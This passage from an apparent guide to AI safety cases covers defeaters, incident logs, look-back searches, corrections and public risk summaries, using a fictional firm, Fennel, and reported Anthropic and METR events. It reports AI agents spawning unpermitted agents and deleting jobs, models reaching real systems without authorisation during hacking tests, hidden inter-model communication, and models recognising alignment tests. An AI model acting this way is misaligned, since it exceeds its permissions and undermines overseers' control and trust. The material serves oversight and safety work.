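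The case can't justify using the agent until the team has dealt with its open defeaters. Under Assurance 2.0, a single open defeater can leave the top claim unsupported, as D1 did at Fennel. When reviewing DeepMind's case, Barrett and Bloomfield treated unresolved defeaters as a sign that it was incomplete.

The two positions are compatible because they concern different decisions. The fictional company is deciding only whether to keep investing in its safety case and the safeguards it describes, and an argument with known gaps may be good enough for that. The researchers consider the draft too immature for residual doubts to be assessed at all. The reviewers were asking whether DeepMind's case could support deployment, which requires far more. A table of defeaters should therefore state which decision the safety case is meant to support.

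Fennel chooses six statuses for its defeaters and writes down what each one means:

| Status | Meaning | What the entry must include |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Nobody has settled the doubt | The next step, its owner and a due date |
| Answered | The team has shown that the doubt is wrong, or has fixed the problem | The evidence or the change |
| Sustained | The doubt is justified and significant | The claims that now lack support |
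| Residual | A minor doubt remains, and someone has accepted its risk | The risk assessment, the approver and an expiry date |
| Dismissed | The doubt isn't relevant to this case | The reason |
| Superseded | The team has withdrawn the part that the doubt challenged | A link to the replacement, if there is one |

A draft case can have any number of open defeaters. Before the case goes to the chief executive for a release decision, the team must settle every open or sustained defeater that affects the top claim, or narrow the claim. For example, if nobody could settle a doubt about how Fennel 2.0 behaves with web search, the team could limit the claim to the model without web search, and Fennel would have to release the model that way.

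## Recording incidents and reopening the entries they touch

A safety case can fail after release if something it relies on stops being true. Engineers extended the request classifier to the reseller's route on 29 May, and Fennel's entry H2 has since recorded that the classifier screens all traffic. On 6 July, an engineer compares the classifier's log with the billing records and finds that about 8,000 requests a day have bypassed the classifier since 22 June.

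On that day, a product team launched a batch service, which lets API customers send a large file of requests overnight at a lower price. The service sends these requests straight to the model. Fennel should have reopened H2 when it added this new route to the model, but the product team thought of the service as a pricing option and didn't tell the safety team.

Fennel now needs a separate entry for the incident, because H2 describes a hazard that exists whether or not anything has gone wrong, while the incident is an event with a beginning and an end. The team also has to find every other entry that relied on all requests passing through the classifier.

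### Six questions about an incident

An incident marked "resolved" may have stopped for unknown reasons, or it may have a fix that nobody has tried. Fennel's log records the answers to six questions, each with its own date.

| Question | What counts as an answer | 6 July | 10 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it happen? | Records of the event, with its start and end | Yes, since 22 June; about 112,000 requests | Same |
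| Has it stopped? | A check that it is no longer happening | Yes; engineers paused the batch service | Yes |
| Is the cause known? | An explanation that records or a repeat of the event confirm | Yes; the service bypasses the classifier | Same |
| Did it do harm? | A search of records from the whole period | Unverified | 11 harmful answers found; effect on victims unknown |
| Is the fix in place? | A record of it acting in the live service | No | Yes, since 9 July |
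| Does the fix work? | A test after installation | No test yet | Yes; it blocked 189 of 200 attacks sent through the batch service |

For the second question, the log should record both how long the incident went unnoticed and how quickly people responded. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had obtained an access key and used models outside their assigned work. The Next Web reports that Anthropic contained this within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the access had been open for several weeks. An entry that gave only the 90-minute response time would mislead readers about the length of the exposure.

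The cause of an incident may never be confirmed. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post by a security specialist, describes how an AI agent at Anthropic started other agents without the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but can't confirm this, because its monitoring didn't cover those agents and left no record. The entry should therefore read "believed to be a mistake; no records", and nobody should later shorten that to "mistake".

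Developers most often skip the last question. Anthropic tries not to let its training process grade a model's written reasoning, because such grading could teach the model to hide its real thinking. The company, as quoted by thezvi, believed it had removed almost all the ways this grading happened by accident, then discovered more. It estimates that the problem affected 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Each earlier fix may have worked on the fault it was meant for, but a test of the whole training process would have shown whether other faults remained.

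### Searching for harm

On the afternoon of 6 July, Fennel could truthfully have announced that it had no evidence of harm from the batch service, because nobody had looked for any. "No evidence of harm" describes what people have found so far, and it is true of every incident on the day it is discovered. "Evidence of no harm" requires somebody to have searched in a way that would probably have found harm, and to have found none.

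Such a search, often called a look-back, requires:

- a description of what misuse would look like in the records;
- records from the whole period and from everyone who had access;
- a way of picking out suspicious records, with an estimate of how many it misses;
- people who read what it picks out, and a count of what they left unread.

Fennel keeps requests and answers for 30 days, so it still has all 112,000. On 7 July, the team runs them through the classifier, which flags 140. Two people read all 140 and find 11 harmful requests that the model answered. All 11 asked for fraudulent messages and came from two accounts. The classifier caught 95% of the attacks in April's test, so the true total is probably about 11 ÷ 0.95 = 11.6, and the team has missed perhaps one. It could have missed more if these customers word their requests differently from the testers.

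The search shows what the model answered but not what happened next. To learn whether anyone lost money, Fennel would have to trace the people who received the messages, which may be impossible, so the log records the number of harmful answers and lists the effect on victims as unknown.

A review of past activity can only go back as far as the data has been kept. If the engineer had made her comparison in September, the data from the first weeks of the incident would have been gone. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days. That would be an improvement for customers whose data it doesn't keep at all, but if a gap on such a route lasted eleven months, nobody could search about ten of them.

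### Eleven months without biological classifiers

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes a much larger incident of this kind. The company pays people through outside vendors to talk to its models and rate their answers, and uses the results in training. In May 2025, Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons, but until April 2026 these classifiers did not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms. Roughly 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with a model.

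The cause was a request setting, or flag, that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It stopped the classifiers from blocking anything and switched off the recording of their alerts. The ordinary review process therefore had no alerts to work from, which would have looked the same as an absence of misuse.

Anthropic didn't vet these people itself, and many of the vendors had no screening that could stop even a relatively unsophisticated attacker. The Next Web, citing a footnote, reports that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of these vendors, for example in red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses).

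Anthropic's regular comparison of its own, Amazon's and Google's platforms could not reveal the gap because it did not cover the human feedback platforms.

#### The look-back

Anthropic still had the transcripts, so it could search them afterwards. It had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything people had written during the period and flag harmful biological content. The results went through several stages:

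| Stage | Transcripts |
|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 1,197 |
| From Anthropic's own teams on the same platforms | 757 |
| From outside those teams | 440 |
| Of the 440, from deliberate red-teaming | 378 |
| Of the 440, other conversations | 62 |

*Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*, an article on the French technology site Clubic, gives the subtotal of 440 conversations. Of these, 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read 30 of those, chosen at random, and all 62 of the others. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

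The 348 unread red-teaming transcripts leave some doubt. If 34 of the 378 had been concerning, the chance that a random 30 included none of them would be

(344/378) × (343/377) × … × (315/349) = 5.2%

With 35 concerning transcripts, the chance of a clean sample falls to 4.8%. By the usual 95% convention, the clean sample is consistent with up to 34 concerning transcripts, or 9.0% of the 378. The ordinary formula for zero findings gives a slightly higher limit of 9.5% because it doesn't account for the sample coming from a small, fixed set.

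A vendor's red-teamer who wanted to misuse the model could also have explained it away easily, since asking dangerous questions was the job. Readers would find misuse hardest to recognise in these transcripts, and they read only 8% of them. Reading the other 348 would have taken a small team a few more days, and seems worth doing.

Reading them all would still reveal nothing about conversations that Sonnet 5 didn't flag. The number it missed depends on how well it recognises misuse, and this matters more than the sample of 30. The right-hand column shows how many concerning conversations could have taken place outside red-teaming with at least a 5% chance that Sonnet 5 flagged none of them. These figures are based on the assumptions that Sonnet 5 misses each one independently with a given probability and that staff recognise every one they read.

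| Share the screen misses | Largest number consistent with no findings |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 90% | 28 |
| 99% | 298 |

A good screen should catch far more than 1% of plain requests for help with a weapon. But someone who expected monitoring would disguise their questions, perhaps as ordinary coursework, and a screen that missed one of their conversations would probably miss the rest. Because these misses would not be independent, the true number could be much higher than the table allows.

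The Next Web's account of the look-back gives no miss rate. Anthropic could estimate one from its red-teaming records by counting how many conversations in which people deliberately sought dangerous biological help were missed by the screen. The estimate might be too low if real attackers are more careful than red-teamers. Reading random unflagged conversations would help much less, because misuse is so rare. Even if reviewers read 3,000 and found nothing concerning, that would only show that fewer than about one conversation in 1,000 is concerning, and the total could still be large.

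The look-back is better evidence against a long campaign, which Anthropic expects an amateur would need, than against a single conversation. If someone held 30 concerning conversations, a screen that misses 90% of such conversations would have only a 4% chance of missing all 30, assuming the misses were independent. This supports Anthropic's conclusion, provided that nobody disguised a whole campaign and that a single session isn't enough.

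An outside reader's incident log might therefore contain:

- **Did it happen?** Yes, from May 2025 to April 2026, in about 133 million exchanges.
- **Has it stopped?** Yes, since April 2026.
- **Is the cause known?** Yes. An internal-use flag switched off both the blocking and the recording of alerts.
- **Did it do harm?** None found. A sustained, undisguised attempt is unlikely. Isolated or disguised misuse: not ruled out.
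- **Is the fix in place?** Yes, by Anthropic's account.
- **Does the fix work?** Unverified from outside.

An independent review published in October doesn't change these answers. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR assessed a different part of the August report in their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), and they worked only from the report.

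### Re-rating the February assessment

In its first risk report, published in February, Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". The company now writes that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". In August, Anthropic changed its assessment of the February risk to "low".

The rating describes risk, and for all of February the main safeguard did not cover a route open to tens of thousands of people. That justifies the change even though the look-back found no misuse. Similarly, a factory whose fire alarm was disconnected for a year was at higher risk even if there was no fire.

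Anthropic also concluded more broadly that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". This is probably the most useful line in the account, because a setting that can silently disable a safeguard on one platform may well exist elsewhere. That possibility should have its own entry, with the status "unverified" and a search for such settings as the next step.

A second rating in the August report went from "very low" to "low", and readers can easily confuse it with the first. It concerns misalignment in high-stakes settings, roughly the risk that a model causes a catastrophe by acting against human interests. Axios reports that Anthropic raised the rating because of recent cybersecurity incidents. The company added that its arguments "likely still support" the old rating, and that it raised the rating to allow for uncertainty.

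| | Chemical and biological weapons | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Change | "Very low" to "low" | "Very low" to "low" |
| Period that the new rating covers | February 2026 | Up to 15 July 2026 |
| Reason | The earlier assessment left out a route | More uncertainty after incidents |
| Was the earlier rating wrong? | Yes, in Anthropic's revised judgement | Not according to Anthropic |

The change to the biological rating corrects a mistake, so anyone who relied on the old rating for a decision in March should reconsider that decision. The change to the misalignment rating is an update, which matters for their next decisions but is no reason to revisit the earlier one.

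### Anthropic's measures of 31 August

The incidents behind the misalignment rating happened during tests of models' hacking ability. Anthropic reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three cases, after a mistake left an outside company's test environment connected to the internet. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions in a test where the institute had deliberately given it internet access. In both sets of tests, the models ran without their usual cybersecurity safeguards so that evaluators could see what they were capable of.

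Anthropic's post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes what the company did next. The measures were at very different stages. The last column of the table suggests what evidence a register should require.

| Measure | State on 31 August | What would show that it works |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier that detects attempts to escape a test, blocks them and alerts a person | Done for internal evaluations | The share of staged escapes that it stops |
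| Stronger isolation for high-risk internal hacking tests | Done | The result of attacks on the isolation, which are under way |
| A similar classifier for risky training environments | Done for some; an updated version planned for others | Staged escapes in each type of environment |
| Wider monitoring of agents that staff use | Done for most uses | A count of the uses still outside it |
| Rules for outside organisations that test models with reduced safeguards | Done; Anthropic has asked them all to commit to the rules | An inspection of each test environment |
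| Repairs to badly configured internal test environments | Under way | A repeat of the search that found them |
| Controls to stop staff from accidentally running agents with weaker protection | Under way | An attempt to run one |
| Rules for partners who have access to Mythos 5 | Under way | An inspection, as above |
| Analysis of why the models acted as they did | Under way | Publication of the methods and results |
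| Manual review of some training environments, which remain paused | Planned | A record of each decision to restart |
| Independent review by METR | Planned | Its publication |

"Done" here means that Anthropic has installed a measure or made a request. For the classifier, that is the second of the six claims about a safeguard. The claims that it works and that it covers every test come later. Anthropic calls the first measures preliminary.

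The pauses were a containment measure, and Anthropic has lifted most of them. Hacking tests have resumed inside and outside the company, as has most of the paused training. An entry that still listed "evaluations paused" as a safeguard in September would be out of date.

Anthropic also ran automated monitors over transcripts of its recent internal evaluations. In tests run inside Anthropic's own isolation tools, the monitors found no case of a model breaking out to reach something outside. They found configuration mistakes that models had exploited, though none had compromised outside systems. This review was also retrospective, and the monitors may have missed incidents.

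Anthropic acknowledges in the post that its automated monitors flagged faulty training environments, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false positives, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The company is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. A log that required a reason for each dismissal would let the company find earlier dismissals that don't meet the new criteria.

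The evaluation incidents and the classifier gap both arose in areas that nobody had listed, while the safeguards were reasonably strong where Anthropic had applied them. Since April, Anthropic had put a great deal of effort into security and had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. This work did not cover evaluations, especially those that other organisations ran.

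#### What a member of Congress found missing

Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Anthropic about the July incidents on 10 August, and the company replied on 24 August. In a second letter, of 2 September, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient and set out what it had left open. Most of his points fit the six questions:

- **Did it happen, and how often?** Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs. Casar wanted to know which models, tests and dates these covered, and whether the company could affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. He also asked how often in the past year an internal model had acted outside the environment it was supposed to stay in.
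- **Is the cause known?** He asked for the instructions the models had received, their reasoning, and a list of what Anthropic still didn't know.
- **Did it do harm?** One model had tried to obtain money, and he asked how close it came.
- **Does the fix work?** Anthropic had assured him that its normal safeguards "would have prevented the behavior". He objected that nobody outside could test this without the logs, which the company had not released.

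He also asked who had noticed anything strange before 23 July, when Anthropic began its review. By the company's account, the earliest incident was in April, so it went undetected for about three months. The review started two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. In late May, a team at OpenAI had seen its models communicating without authorisation, but nobody passed on how significant this was. An incident log should therefore accept entries for anything that looks odd, before anyone knows whether it counts as an incident.

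Casar is right that outsiders can't verify an assurance without logs. Some of his other questions were premature, because Anthropic had said on 31 August that it was still investigating what the models believed about their environments. "Under investigation" is an acceptable answer if it comes with a date, and he did ask for a date by which the company would publish a full report. He asked for complete answers by 15 September. In a register, each of his questions would be a check due on that date, and it would stay open until somebody filed the answer.

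### Reopening the entries

An incident is the most obvious reason to reopen an entry, but a status can lapse without one.

| Trigger | What it puts in doubt | Example at Fennel |
|---|---|---|
| An incident | Every status that relied on the assumption that failed | The batch service bypasses the classifier |
| A new model | Tests of the old model, and of safeguards around it | The team will have to repeat the tests for H1 and H2 on the next version |
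| A new use | Dismissals and acceptances that assumed the old uses | The monitor maker's contract voids the dismissal of H4 |
| An expired test | The finding that rests on it | H1 reaches its review date |

H1 expired on its review date, 1 July, because the outside specialist wasn't free until mid-July, and its standing went back to "unverified". The chief executive's acceptance of defeater D1 ended on the same day, which left the safety case without support for its claim about biological weapons. She accepted the risk of keeping the model available until 17 July. On 14 July, the specialist tried 300 new questions and again got no usable answers. H1 is now "ruled out" until 1 October, and she has renewed her acceptance of D1 until then.

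After an incident, the safety team follows these steps:

1. Write down the assumption that failed, in general terms.
2. Search the register, the safety case and the log of open checks for anything that shares it.
3. Reopen those entries the same day, before investigating them.
4. Work out from what date each status was wrong.
5. Add a dated correction, and leave the old text in place.
6. Tell the people who relied on the old status.

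What the search finds depends on the wording in the first step. "The batch service skipped the classifier" would lead only to H2. Fennel instead writes "every request passes through the classifier", which also leads to H3, because the engineers had designed the automatic detection of bulk abuse to read the classifier's log. That design would have missed abuse through the batch service, the product best suited to sending fraudulent messages in bulk. The chief technology officer's acceptance of H3 is void until he reviews it. He renews it on 10 July, with the same end date of 30 September, after the engineers change the design to read billing records instead.

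Reopening entries before investigating them will produce some false alarms. A team that does this after every small incident may find half of its register open at once, and people will start to ignore the "open" label. Fennel reopens only the entries whose status depends on the failed assumption, and leaves alone those that merely mention the classifier. For example, the test for H1 used no safeguards, so the batch service does not affect it.

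A search of the register can't find an assumption that nobody wrote down. Anthropic's February assessment didn't mention the human feedback platforms, so a search for them would have returned nothing. The team should therefore also look outside the register. After an incident like Anthropic's, it could list every setting that can switch off a safeguard and every product that uses one, then check that each appears in an entry. The Next Web reports that Anthropic disclosed its failures partly so that other developers would look for the same gaps.

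#### Corrections that keep the old text

The fourth step determines what the correction should say. Anthropic's biological rating was wrong from the day it appeared. Fennel's statement that the classifier screened all traffic was true when the team wrote it on 29 May, and became false on 22 June. If the team simply replaced it with "batch service unscreened until 9 July", a reader might think that the coverage check in May had been careless. The correction reads:

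> This entry, dated 6 July 2026, corrects the 29 May entry for H2, the request classifier. It replaces "screens all traffic" with "screened all traffic until 21 June; has not screened the batch service since 22 June". The correction was needed because nobody reported a new route to the safety team. H3 and the safety case rely on H2. The head of safety approved the correction.

On 9 July, the team adds another line for the fix and leaves this one as it is.

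METR has shown how to do this with a longer document. After METR reviewed Anthropic's February report, Anthropic planned changes to the section on automated research. METR published both its original review and an updated one, each with an appendix listing the differences. It recommended that people use the original because it covers the report as METR first received it. If METR had published only the updated review, readers could not have told which of the report's problems the review had prompted Anthropic to fix.

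A correction can also narrow a claim that was too broad. In the list of changes to a revised risk update, Anthropic clarifies that it had red-teamed "one key component of the monitoring system rather than the full system". Under Fennel's rules, this correction would have changed the monitoring system's status from "verified" to "partly verified", even though nobody had run a new test and nothing had gone wrong. Changes like this are easy to mistake for editorial fixes, so they should go through the same six steps as an incident.

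### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Some incidents have to go to an authority as well as into the log. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to a timetable, which the Future of Life Institute summarises:

| Report | Deadline |
|---|---|
| First report | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on how serious the incident is |
| Updates | Every four weeks until the incident is resolved |
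| Final report | Within 60 days after that |

The reports must cover the timeline, the chain of events, the model's role, the harm and who suffered it, the root cause and the corrective actions. Companies must keep the documentation for at least five years. They must also watch for incidents in news coverage, research papers and public databases, and give users and other outsiders a clear way to report them.

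This arrangement provides for follow-up, which suits a log with separate questions. Two days after discovering an incident, a developer may be able to answer only the first two. It can send those answers and mark the others "not yet known". The four-weekly updates then give it a reason to fill in the rest. But the updates end when the incident is resolved, so a developer that declares the incident resolved as soon as it has installed a fix would stop reporting before anyone had tested the fix. Fennel counts an incident as resolved only when all six questions have an answer.

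California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, a state law on the most capable AI models, have their own incident reporting rules. A developer should copy three things from the text of each law into its incident log: the deadline, the event from which the deadline is counted, and whether the law requires a further report once more is known. The starting date is easy to get wrong. Fennel's incident began on 22 June, but nobody at the company knew about it until 6 July. A 15-day deadline counted from 22 June would have left one day to report it.

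The Future of Life Institute found no published frameworks for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. The companies may have procedures they haven't published, and the institute's summary lists no company documents from after October 2025. OpenAI told the institute that it had incident plans with thresholds for escalation, and that it had withdrawn a model update because a version of GPT-4o flattered users too much.

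## Publishing statuses and checking them from outside

Fennel has so far written its register for its own staff. In July, the hospital that may use the bedside monitors asks what the company knows about its model's risks, and two other customers want the same information. The chief executive decides to publish a summary. Outside readers can't open the evidence or ask the safety team what an entry means, so the summary has to show how far they can trust each status.

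### The internal register

The team updates H2 first. In May, an outside team tried 120 attacks of its own, and the request classifier blocked 112 (93%). In Fennel's tests, it blocked 95% in April and 94.5% on the batch service in July. The specification requires it to block at least 95%, so it narrowly missed the target in May and July. The chief technology officer accepted this risk for the public release, and accepted it again on 17 July, after engineers had fixed the batch service.

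On 20 July, the register looks like this. D. Marsh is the author of every entry.

| Field | H1 | H2 | H3 | H4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The model gives a novice detailed help with making a biological weapon | The model answers harmful requests | Customers use high-volume accounts to abuse the model | A customer builds the model into a medical device |
| Scope and model version | Fennel 2.0, chat app and API, with web search; not versions that customers have trained further | Fennel 2.0; chat app, direct API, reseller and batch service | Fennel 2.0, API accounts only | Fennel 2.0, all customers, including the bedside monitor project |
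| Standing | Ruled out, for usable answers to more than 2% of beginners' questions | Present | Present | Present |
| Decision | None yet | Accepted until 1 October | Accepted until 30 September | None yet; dismissal void since 9 June |
| Safeguards | None claimed | Request classifier: in force on all routes, partly verified. Answer classifier: planned, unverified | Manual review: withdrawn on 15 June. Automatic detection: planned, unverified | Usage policy: in force except for the monitor maker, unverified. Original alarms next to summaries: planned, unverified |
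| Evidence | Tests of 23 March and 14 July: 0 usable answers to 300 questions in each. Defeater D1 is residual | 190 of 200, 112 of 120 and 189 of 200 attacks blocked. Incident from 22 June to 6 July: 11 harmful answers found | Records for the previous model: review caught 30 of 40 abusive accounts a year. Up to 40 may now get through | Contract and policy exception of 9 June. No tests of alarm summaries |
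| Approver | None yet | Chief technology officer | Chief technology officer | None yet; must be the chief executive |
| Date | 15 July | 17 July | 10 July | 10 June |
| Reopening condition | New model version or tool; customers may train the model further; any usable answer in the monthly repeat; 1 October | New version of the model or classifier; new route; drop in screened traffic; 1 October | Complaints about more than five accounts in a month; delay to automatic detection; new model; 30 September | Another medical customer; new version of the model or monitor software; a missed alarm; 1 September |

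Under Fennel's rules, H1 is "resolved" and H2 is "accepted, safeguards not verified", because only the company's own staff have checked that the classifier covers every route. H3 has no safeguard in force, so using the same phrase would make it look safer than it is. The team instead writes "accepted, no safeguard in force". H4 is awaiting a decision.

### The public summary

The summary can leave out staff names, document references and most of the reopening conditions. It has to keep the scope, the date, the kind of evidence and who checked it. Readers also need to know what nobody has verified, and what the company has left out and why.

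| Hazard | Status on 20 July 2026 | Evidence, and who checked | Not verified | Left out, and why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | Ruled out until 1 October for Fennel 2.0 with web search, as a source of usable answers to more than 2% of beginners' questions. Excludes versions that customers train further | Written test, 14 July: no usable answers to 300 questions, so the true rate is probably below 1%. An outside specialist asked the questions | Whether the model holds back on dangerous subjects when tested | Questions and methods, which could help an attacker |
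| Harmful requests | Present on all routes. Risk accepted until 1 October | Three tests, April to July: a filter blocked 93% to 95% of attacks; the target is 95%. An outside team ran one test. One service ran unfiltered from 22 June to 6 July, and staff found 11 harmful answers | Whether the filter covers every route, by anyone outside Fennel; the effect of the 11 answers | Wording of successful attacks, which others could copy |
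| Abuse through high-volume accounts | Present, and the risk has been higher since June. Accepted until 30 September | Staff records for the previous model | A replacement for a safeguard that Fennel withdrew in June | Which safeguard, until the replacement is running, because fraudsters could use the gap |
| Use in medical devices | Present. No decision yet; one project is on hold | No tests yet | Whether customers obey the ban; whether the model leaves out alarms | The customer's name, which is confidential |

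Fennel's marketing manager suggests a shorter version: "Independent experts have tested Fennel 2.0 and found its risks to be low." Outsiders helped test H1 and H2, but no outsider has tested H3 or H4, and nobody found that the risks were low.

H3 was the hardest line to write. If Fennel announced that nobody reviews high-volume accounts, fraudsters might sign up before September. If it left H3 out, customers would probably assume there was nothing to report. Customers who read the published line learn that the risk went up and when they can find out the rest. A clever fraudster could still guess which safeguard is missing, so leaving out its name adds only a little security.

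### What "very low but not negligible" tells a reader

Fennel's summary gives figures where it has them. Developers often have only words for catastrophic risks, because nobody can count how often a catastrophe happens. In the executive summary of its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic gives these ratings:

| Risk | Rating |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by its models | "Very low but not negligible" |
| Automated research and development | "Very low" |
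| Known chemical and biological weapons | "Very low but not negligible" |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" |

A reader can probably infer that Anthropic worries most about novel weapons, but can only guess at the rest. The rating for automated research lacks the phrase "but not negligible", which would imply that this risk is negligible if Anthropic chose every word carefully. But Anthropic doesn't claim this, and just below the ratings it describes all four risks as "low".

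The executive summary doesn't define these words or give numbers for them. One reader might take "very low" to mean a one in 10,000 chance per year, while another might take it to mean one in 100. Over ten years at a constant rate, those become chances of 0.1% and almost 10%, and few people would make the same decision in both cases.

Adding "substantial uncertainty" to a "low" rating is useful because it warns readers that the best guess could be well off, but they still can't tell whether the risk might be high enough for Anthropic to hold back a model. In August, the company instead included uncertainty in the rating itself, raising its misalignment rating to "low" partly to allow for it.

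It is also unclear which risk the ratings describe. Anthropic's report covers both the risk its models add beyond that from other developers' systems and the risk that would exist if every developer had similar models and practices. The executive summary gives each threat a single rating and doesn't indicate which of these it refers to.

Reviewers can also use these words inconsistently. In its 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, METR agreed in the summary that the risk was "low" and later that it was "very low", probably meaning the same thing both times. Yet Axios led its coverage of the August report with a change between these two ratings.

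A developer could avoid much of this by publishing its whole scale, in order, and saying what it would do at each level. Many safety practitioners dislike putting numbers on confidence, and a scale like this doesn't need them. At Fennel, for example, "medium" and "serious" differ in who may accept the risk. A rough number can also help, because it is easier for readers to dispute than a phrase like "very large". Anthropic writes that sabotage could cause a "very large increase" in the likelihood of other catastrophes, and a footnote gives an increase of 50% or more as an example.

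### What "externally reviewed" can mean

An outside reviewer can check more than a reader can, but how much more varies. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is unusually open about what METR could check. METR read the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and some of the underlying data. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, for example that nobody had seen the model deliberately do badly in tests, but it can't publish the answers.

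To check those answers, METR wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen them. It had interviewed only one by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into the newer model, so it largely had to trust them.

In one of its answers, Anthropic first said that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure could have taught the model to hide its thinking. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. If METR had accepted the first answer without question, its review would have repeated the doubtful claim.

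METR concluded that the evidence was strong enough to support the rating, but it still had three significant issues with the report. Anthropic didn't accept every criticism. Anthropic (2025) published the report with both reviews without waiting for everyone to agree, so readers could see the disagreements.

In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", though it thought several supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. It was particularly concerned that the model might recognise alignment tests, and knew of some minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed.

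METR (2026) was harsher in its review of the February risk report's section on automated research, finding that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. The survey of Anthropic's staff was small, its questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which was 6% of the total in a survey of 16 people. METR added that AI could dangerously speed up research well before automating it completely, a possibility the argument left out.

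METR's updated review took Anthropic's planned changes into account. METR had no remaining issues with how Anthropic presented the evidence, but it repeated the point about faster research. Anthropic could correct the miscounted answer by editing the text, but the survey is still weak evidence because it is small.

| What METR reviewed | Does the evidence support the rating? | Does METR agree with the rating? |
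|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, 2025 | Yes, with three significant issues | Yes |
| Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 | Partly; several claims are weak | Yes |
| Automated research, February 2026 | No | Yes |

Anthropic could truthfully describe all three as "externally reviewed; the reviewer agreed". In both 2026 reviews, METR based its agreement partly on events after the release of Opus 4.6, such as weeks of public use without a major incident. Anthropic didn't have that evidence when it released the model, so METR's agreement is weaker support for the decision to release it than for the rating.

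A published status should therefore name the reviewer, the version and the sections reviewed, and summarise what the reviewer could see. It should also give separate verdicts on the evidence and the conclusion. For H2, Fennel would write that an outside team tested the classifier against attacks but did not check its coverage.

### A review by Anthropic's own model

Anthropic's August report contains a review written by Claude. According to The Next Web, the company gave an instance of Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything the company knew. The model took 24 minutes. It first noted its conflict of interest as a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models, then described the draft as candid and largely faithful.

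It also made three criticisms:

- One section was "more reassuring than the full record supports".
- A mechanism that was supposed to keep certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data.
- Anthropic had redacted the whole of an incident that the model considered among the most informative about alignment, when it could have published an abstract version.

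Anthropic called the criticisms fair but published the report anyway. It wrote that addressing the first two in more detail would have been worthwhile if it had had more time.

This review isn't independent, because Anthropic trained the model that wrote it, chose what the model could see and set the question. If Claude models were misaligned in the way the report tries to rule out, a reassuring review from one of them would be worth very little. The criticisms are more useful than the praise because a person can check them. For example, someone at Anthropic can look up how often the data mechanism failed, regardless of who or what noticed the problem.

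The model also had access to far more material than most outside reviewers get. According to its review, the decision to raise the misalignment rating "was genuinely contested inside the company", which readers could not have learned from the rating alone. Whoever maintains a register could reasonably use such a review to find leads, and list it as "checked by own model", separately from any external review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for an external review of the report but, according to thezvi, had not done so for this one.

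### When to redact

Anthropic says it redacted text from its sabotage report on Opus 4.6 where publishing it would directly increase the risk of misuse, or would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify this. Both reasons are legitimate, because a list of the attacks that beat a classifier shows people how to get past it, and a developer that has to give its training methods to competitors may stop writing them down.

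The company decides what to redact, which is a problem because embarrassing facts are often commercially sensitive too. An outsider can test these decisions, as METR did in its 2025 review. METR considered the scope of the redactions, whether it agreed with the stated reasons, whether the redactions struck a fair balance with the public's interest in transparency, and whether the missing text mattered to any disagreement between METR and Anthropic.

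METR found the redactions reasonable. Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred, so readers could see that the rest of the text was complete. Of the redacted information, only the estimates of computing power and some details about the differences between models were material to METR's assessment. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise what it had removed, and the final report states that METR received an estimate but doesn't give the figure.

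The same approach would have worked for the incident that Anthropic redacted in August, if Claude was right that an abstract version was possible. A developer that has to remove the evidence should still publish the status. It can usually say that an incident happened, what kind it was, who has read the full account, and whether it affected the rating.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The most likely cause was fuel that overflowed during mid-air refuelling and reached a hot pipe. A safety case for the Nimrod fleet, finished the year before, should have caught this danger.

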